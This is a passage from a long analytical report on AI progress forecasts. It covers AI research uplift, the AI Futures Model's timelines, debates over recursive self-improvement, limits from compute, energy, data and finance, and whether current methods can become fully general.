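| Weight of labour | Algorithms 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

The size of the overall speed-up matters almost as much. METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. If compute and algorithms contributed equally in the past, the same calculation gives a labour uplift of 2.6 for a speed-up of 1.3, and 25 for a speed-up of 3.

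A different formula also gives a lower answer. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall speed of AI research and development depends on labour with a weight of 0.55 and on computing power with a weight of 0.45. Doubling the speed of progress then takes a labour uplift of only about 3.5 times, because the formula applies to progress as a whole and has no separate step for training compute.

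Cotra notes that the answer of ten is close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff report. This agreement is weak support, because if the staff overestimate their uplift by a factor of two, the true figure is six, which also falls within Cotra's range of four to nine. The estimate of ten is harder to reconcile with Kwa's. An uplift of 2.5 in the spring and 10 in October would mean that the gain over working without AI had grown from 1.5 to 9 in about five months, doubling every two months. That could have happened, especially since Kwa counted only help with coding. But one of the estimates could also be badly wrong, or something other than AI could have caused more of the speed-up.

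### Whether labour can replace experiments

In the Cobb-Douglas model, more labour always helps, however little computing power each researcher has. Critics doubt this assumption because a researcher with ten times as many ideas still has to test them, and experiments on large models need a lot of chips.

The answer depends on how easily labour can substitute for computing power. Suppose substitution is harder than in the Cobb-Douglas model, and the speed of research follows this formula, in which both inputs start at 1:

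speed = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

Ten times as much labour with the same computing power now makes research only 1.8 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times in the Cobb-Douglas model. No amount of labour could more than double the speed. Nobody knows which formula is more accurate. Tadepalli reports that published estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, and Tadepalli's own model leaves out computing power for experiments.

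People who expect a speed-up have two replies. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. The second reply is that the bottleneck has not appeared yet. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) Outsiders can't check METR's findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

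Cheaper experiments help less if a discovery only works at a large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses two such cases: the transformer and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network for each input. AI systems limited to small experiments might test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it.

Training time is another constraint, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from most improvements, and that can take months. Efficiency gains could shorten training, but only if the company doesn't use them to train a larger model instead.

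### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has built these ideas into a model that predicts dates. The model simulates the growth of effective compute. As AI automates more of the coding and research, progress speeds up, which brings further automation sooner. Three of its milestones are:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
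- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute it would take. The original version based this estimate on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains why this was unsatisfactory. The forecasters didn't know which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would, and they disagreed about how superexponential the trend was. They therefore added two other ways to anchor the model, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Of the three methods, they prefer coding uplift. All three gave similar dates,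 and each author decided how much weight to give them.

A simplified version of the uplift method has only three parameters. It assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here *u* is the present uplift and *d* is the doubling time of the gain in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, estimated in August 2026 that *u* was 2, *d* was 5 months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one parameter at a time moves the date considerably:

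| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.2, the top of METR's experimental range | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4, as in Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The doubling time comes partly from self-reports. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still correct if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but it is too short if the exaggeration grows.

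In August the three authors' overall forecasts still differed by more than two years. The median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The METR assessment changed their minds. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. The authors attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, a result to which even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance. They used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

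| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

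Research taste is skill at choosing experiments worth running. The first method assumes automation brings no further acceleration, yet still gives a date in 2027. The forecast therefore depends less on future acceleration than on whether AI has been improving as fast as it assumes.

The February date needs more caution. Filtering means running many simulations with different assumptions and discarding those that don't match what happened, and very few matched here. Those few may have had the right assumptions, or they may have reached the right speed for the wrong reasons, in which case their later dates mean little. Requiring the simulations to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the predicted dates later.

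The methods also share much of their evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's own figures or its employees' impressions, and the METR assessment, which influenced the authors most, also covers Anthropic. Their agreement on 2027 is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

### Erdil's doubts and the replies

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is advancing quickly but doubts that the loop of AI improving AI will run very far. In a discussion with Kokotajlo on 27 November, hosted by Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of a software-only explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

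Erdil questions how long the explosion would last as well as whether it would happen. To get something like ten years of progress in six months with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, AI researchers would have to improve their methods by many orders of magnitude before progress fizzled out. Erdil thinks the evidence is not strong enough to make this likely. The value of *r* would have to stay above 1 through a long series of doublings, and past data on human research can't show that it would.

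Kokotajlo replied that current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly once AI was doing the research. This assumes that AI can do the research well enough while it still has those weaknesses. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI to take about another three decades. Erdil has since moved toward shorter timelines.

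In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, defends the feedback loop against two related objections. One is that AI research is not a verifiable task, because most of the work is deciding what to measure. Patel answers that researchers already have good measures, including pretraining loss and how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. But pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so it would have been a poor measure of progress over that period.

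The other objection is that progress depends on data, which AI researchers can't simply invent. Patel and a student at Princeton compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers do, so AI could take over that work too. This answers the objection for pretraining, but not for jobs where the needed experience was never written down.

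AI research is a narrow field, so an AI could be good at it without being general. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do a video editor's job. Still, Patel expects an AI that excels at AI research to produce more general systems, because new learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. For example, the transformer was invented for translation and now also generates images, and developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding.

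The two participants in the November debate made predictions that can soon be tested. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

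## The case that limits on compute, energy, data and money will slow progress

AI systems that do AI research still need chips, and making and running chips takes factories, electricity and money. AI companies have been multiplying their use of all of these every year. Forecasters who expect a slowdown think this pace has to end within a few years, and that progress will slow when it does. Benjamin Todd argues in *The Case for AGI by 2030* that either AI becomes able to speed up research by around 2030, or progress will probably slow significantly.

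Three kinds of limits could slow progress. Physical limits, such as the minimum energy an operation needs or the minimum time a signal takes to travel between chips, come from the laws of nature. Material and economic limits come from the supply of chips, power, training data and investment. Mathematical limits come from diminishing returns, when each improvement takes more computing power than the last. Money can ease some material limits, for example by paying for another power station, but it can't change physical limits such as the speed of light.

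### Diminishing returns in the scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used in training it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their pretraining loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is never perfectly predictable. The other two terms add up to the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

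The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The program searching for the best constants had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded β down from 0.2849, which alone changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Because of these two errors, the published fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for its model Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed DeepMind's main advice, but the exponents are still uncertain. A refit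 in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) puts β at 0.44 to 0.46.

To see what ten times more compute buys, note that the computation *C* needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. The loss is lowest when *N* grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and *D* grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Both reducible terms then shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The published values of 0.34 and 0.28 give an exponent of −0.154. Ten times more compute therefore lowers the reducible loss by 30%, since 10^−0.154 is 0.70. The corrected values give a reduction of 34%, and the 2026 refit gives 36% or 37%.

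Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives these losses for Chinchilla and for larger models of the same kind:

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053 and the third by only 0.023. Returns have diminished in this way all along, so this limit does not take effect at any particular date.

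However, smaller reductions in loss do not necessarily mean smaller gains in ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that time horizons grow as training compute to the power 0.454 when methods stay the same. Each tenfold increase in compute then makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, however large the model already is. The scaling law therefore makes steady growth expensive, because compute has to keep multiplying, but it does not put a ceiling on ability. The law's constants can also improve, since they describe one way of training on one kind of text. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than before.

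### Physical limits

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, known as the Landauer limit. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules, more than 200 million times the limit. Chips can improve by far less than that, because a single operation involves many bits and ordinary circuits need energy well above the limit to work reliably. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chips' energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, even a hundredfold gain would take almost 14 years.

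Communication delays also limit training. Training adjusts a model's weights in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. Adding chips lets a developer process more text per step, but it can't make the steps overlap. If delays made each step take at least one second, for example, a nine-month training run could have at most about 24 million steps. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* calls this the "latency wall" and examines it alongside power, chip manufacturing and data. The study concluded that training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, includes shortages of chips or energy, tight regulation and a shift in investor sentiment among the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown. It does not list communication delays, so they are unlikely to hold back training this decade.

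### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, tracks most of the inputs. The table also includes Epoch AI's figures for the largest data centre's computing capacity and power, and for company spending from *Data Insights*.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
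| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 times |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5 times |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times |

The first figure is the least certain for 2026, because companies have published little about their training runs since early 2025. The largest run with a public estimate is still the one for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI.

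Training compute has grown twice as fast as the supply of new chips. That can't last, because the things that make it possible, such as longer training runs, have limits. Epoch AI found that training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, but that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that waited could start with better chips and methods and finish with a better model. Leading developers will probably reach nine months around 2027. If everything else stayed the same, fivefold annual growth in training compute would then drop to about 3.6-fold.

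The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they have 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry.

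### Chips and power

In 2025 the scarcest parts of the chip supply were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors in one unit. Epoch AI found that processors were not the bottleneck. Manufacturers can expand capacity for all three, but upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. Output can still jump when a new generation of chips arrives. The computing power of the Google-designed AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

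Large data centres also take time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this will slow the growth of compute, since larger projects take longer and investors have to commit money before they know how the last expansion turned out. Among its examples of gigawatt-scale sites, Crusoe's campus in Abilene takes two years and Meta's Hyperion takes four or five. Its own estimate was close to two years, which has been accurate so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the building time for a gigawatt data centre at about 2.1 years, and expected Hyperion to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest site by January 2028. Ten-gigawatt sites may still take longer.

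AI data centres worldwide could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly as much as New York State uses at peak demand. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, and the company expects to pass 10 in 2027. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest sites are now approaching 1 gigawatt, and if the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 16 gigawatts in early 2030.

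Power is less of an obstacle than these figures suggest, because AI companies can afford to pay a lot for it. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even if electricity cost twice as much, the project would cost only slightly more. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI has described how a ten-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

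### Money

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The largest cloud companies are on course to invest about $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, their investment was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the end of the year, so they will depend more on borrowing to expand.

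So far, lenders have been willing to fund AI expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, which the company had announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for chips and the rest for five data centres. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, guaranteed $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that had no guarantee and would be repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

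The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and puts the investment needed by 2030 at almost $7 trillion. The two views may be about different borrowers. The Information was introducing a panel of executives from three specialised cloud companies, which don't have a supplier like Google or Broadcom to guarantee every loan. But guarantees move risk to the suppliers, so if Anthropic's revenue fell short, Broadcom would lose money too.

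The size of the world economy sets a firmer limit. Suppose AI investment is $1 trillion in 2027, close to 1% of world output, and the leading companies can't increase their share of that investment. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, the industry has to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year to quadruple the computing power it buys. That means spending $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop otherwise, because even constant spending adds more chips every year, and the chips keep getting better.

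### Training data since the warnings of 2024

Developers once seemed likely to run out of text before money. The Longterm Wiki summarises Epoch AI's older estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist and that developers would use them up between 2026 and 2032.

Under the scaling law, with 20 tokens per parameter and about six operations per parameter per token, that stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough for a training run of roughly 2.7 × 10^28 operations. That is 54 times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that size in about two and a half years, in early 2028. Training on the same text more than once would delay that date.

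Since those estimates, developers have come to rely less on human-written text. Todd describes how a reasoning model can attempt 100,000 mathematical problems, and developers can then train the next model on only the correct solutions. Because a program can check the answers, the new data can be better than most data on the internet. Patel compared datasets and found that better filtering of existing text has also helped.

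These methods don't remove the data limit in every field. Judging a business strategy or a piece of writing is slow, so models can't produce reliable training examples of these as easily as they can for coding and mathematics. The data shortage is therefore likely to hold back the generality of AI systems more than their skill in those two fields.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

Some recent progress may have come from a source that was cheap only at first. When OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, it spent very little compute on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. It could then increase that amount tenfold, and tenfold again, without making the whole training run much more expensive. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, explains why this has to end. If pretraining takes one unit of compute, the costs are:

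| Compute for RL | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* likewise expected the compute used for RL to grow tenfold every few months until it caught up with total training compute, perhaps within a year. It would then slow to about fourfold a year.

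Ord also found that RL is an inefficient use of compute. Raising a model's score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more compute when the model used it to think longer, but about 10,000 times more when developers used it for RL. Ord estimated, more roughly, that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Companies had already made an increase of about that size while at most doubling the total cost of training, but the next such increase would cost a million times as much.

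One explanation for the poor scaling is that RL gives a model very little to learn from. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that a long attempt ending in success or failure provides at most one bit of information, and that such attempts often exceed 10,000 tokens. This isn't a full explanation. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, every gain would require 10,000 times more compute, but the next tenfold increase in compute would help just as much as before. The returns get worse only if the information per token falls during training, which can happen as attempts get longer.

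In October 2025 Ord expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute. Yet a year later METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Ord could still be right about the cost of RL, because pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026 and may have made up for slower gains from RL. Developers may also have found more efficient ways to do RL.

### The cost of running agents

A company might train a capable agent and then find it too expensive to use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used METR's data to calculate how much agents cost per hour of human work they replace. For each model, Ord found the task length at which this cost was lowest and the cost near the model's limit.

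At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Harder tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon, where it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that affordable agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

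This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Ord's costs may be overestimates. METR only estimated the prices of GPT-5 and o3, using those of the more expensive o1, and Ord warned that the estimates might be several times too high. His method also calculates costs from the most a model may spend on any task, and that limit has to be high enough for the model to succeed on some tasks much longer than its horizon. If a model may spend $20 on each task but usually solves two-hour tasks for $2, the method gives $10 an hour, while successes actually cost $1 an hour.

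A shortage of chips could still keep prices up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing three- to fourfold. More efficient use of chips has helped. In the year to November 2026, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

### How much slower compute growth would delay progress

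Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's trend. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Over time, this gives two relationships between growth rates:

horizon growth = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

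growth in algorithmic efficiency = r × growth in experimental compute

Here γ is the power of 0.454 mentioned above, and *r* measures the returns to research, as it did for the software explosion. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate *g*, the equations combine into one:

horizon growth = γ × (1 + r) × g

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. Algorithmic progress can't make up the difference, because it slows by the same proportion.

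Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in method. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between horizon and compute was close to a straight line, with some levelling off at the top. They based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be even longer.

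The model's central assumption is that compute, not labour, limits research. This rules out a software explosion, so the model can't be used as evidence against one. But adding a growing staff of human researchers changes the result little, and halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

Progress has already been faster than the projected dates implied. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from o3 gives a 40-hour horizon in late 2027, but GPT-6 Astra reached about that length a year earlier. In OpenAI's data up to 2025, horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate. Since then, horizons have grown about tenfold a year, while the leading companies' compute has grown about fourfold. Either the returns to compute have improved, or something else now contributes more.

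A slowdown would still matter, but it would start later. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a year of human work (2,000 hours) in July 2028. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, it reaches a year in about February 2029 instead. It would reach one month in mid-2027, before the slowdown began.

### Which limits are fundamental

The minimum energy per operation and the delay between chips are fundamental limits, but AI systems are not close to either. The lowest loss the scaling law allows, *E*, is fundamental only for a given kind of text, and nobody has shown that it limits what a model can do. Chips, power stations and data centres are expensive and slow to build, but companies can build more of them. Human-written text is finite, though developers can replace some of it with model-generated data.

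No law of nature limits investment, but the AI industry can't spend more than the world economy can provide. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, the growth of compute will have to slow, probably between 2028 and 2030. It could slow sooner if investors lose confidence.

The size of the slowdown would depend mainly on how quickly algorithms improve. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and think more investment in algorithms will partly offset this. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have made training compute go 3.5 times further each year, though their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, the 3.5 estimate means effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year.

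Suppose growth in training compute slows to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing, and time horizons grow in proportion to effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the doubling time for time horizons lengthens from 3.6 months to about 4.7. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute, it lengthens to about 6.3 months. Either would be a real slowdown, but progress would still be slightly faster than the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported.

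## Whether present methods can become fully general

A shortage of chips, power or money would only delay progress, but several prominent researchers expect present methods to reach a ceiling. They think today's systems lack something that general intelligence requires, and that making them larger won't supply it.

Whether present methods can become fully general depends on what counts as a present method. In 2020, the standard method was to pretrain a transformer on text. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. The question now is whether the methods of late 2026 can become fully general without another change of that size.

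### What the critics think is missing

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that pretraining teaches a model to predict what people would say, whereas an intelligent system has to predict what will happen and learn when it is wrong. Animals do this all their lives, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Reinforcement learning addresses part of this objection, because models learn from the results of their own actions. But they do so only on tasks that developers set up in advance, and they don't learn from the work they later do for users.

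Patel made a similar complaint in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). New employees become valuable over months as they learn how a company works and correct their own mistakes. A model can write notes for its next session, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

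François Chollet, an AI researcher, is more concerned with how many examples a system needs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, high skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test this efficiency directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is to arrange nine copies of a two-by-two grid in a square and mirror the middle row of copies. People usually see such a rule after two or three examples.

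The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks work well on cases similar to their training data and poorly on others. He wants to combine them with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he counted the gains that models make from running code as support for this view, since a program that runs code is a symbolic system. If he is right, present methods already include some of what he thought was missing.

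Yann LeCun thinks that systems need a model of the physical world, and that they can't get it from text. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds such world models. One of LeCun's arguments compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

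That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. But bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns, because each moment of vision is almost the same as the one before. People born blind receive almost none of this data and still develop general intelligence, so the amount of visual data can't be the main difference between children and language models. LeCun could still be right that acting in a physical world is essential, since blind children also act in one.

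*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that much of the obstacle lies outside the models. A chess program can play millions of games in a day, but nobody can launch a million products to learn which ones sell. In many jobs the important knowledge is unwritten, and gaining it takes real experiments that are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. The paper also argues that chance limits how well anyone can do some tasks, such as forecasting political events, so a much more capable system would do only slightly better than trained people. If they are right, a new learning method like those Sutton or LeCun wants would help less than its supporters expect.

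### How much more general systems have become

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to turn generality into a score. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. They took ten areas of ability from a psychological theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

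| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Six of the ten scores rose by at least two points, and none fell. The total grew by 30 points in 29 months, and extending that line gives 100 points in early 2029. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the total could not exceed 90 if long-term memory, the weakness that Sutton and Patel describe, stayed at zero. Adding up the points also hides how much one weakness can matter, since a person with amnesia would struggle in most jobs despite doing well in the other nine areas.

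Benchmark scores give another reason to think that models have a general ability. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared dozens of language models on standard benchmarks and found that one factor explained nearly 80% of the differences between them. A model that does better on science questions usually does better on coding too. Capability indices such as Epoch AI's depend on this pattern, because a single score would mean little if different benchmarks ranked the models differently. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI found a similar factor in newer models. It also found a second, smaller factor, with Claude models better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their general level would predict.

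The common factor does not prove that learning one subject improves another. Suppose a school taught every pupil the same subjects, but some pupils attended for five years and others for ten. Pupils with higher marks in French would tend to have higher marks in chemistry, even if learning French did nothing for chemistry. Similarly, developers train each new model with more computing power and better data in many subjects at once, which could raise its scores in all of them. The factor also leaves out anything that benchmarks don't test, including most physical work.

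METR checked whether abilities outside software were growing at a similar rate. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science questions, operating a computer by sight, understanding video, and driving. The median doubling time was about four months, but doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with driving the slowest. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 17 months grows less than threefold, so AI can improve in every area while the gaps between areas widen.

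In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models misread the screen. If both horizons double every four months, visual computer use lags software by about 21 to 27 months. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Growing from two minutes to a working day takes almost eight doublings, which would take less than three years at the median rate and 11 years at the slowest.

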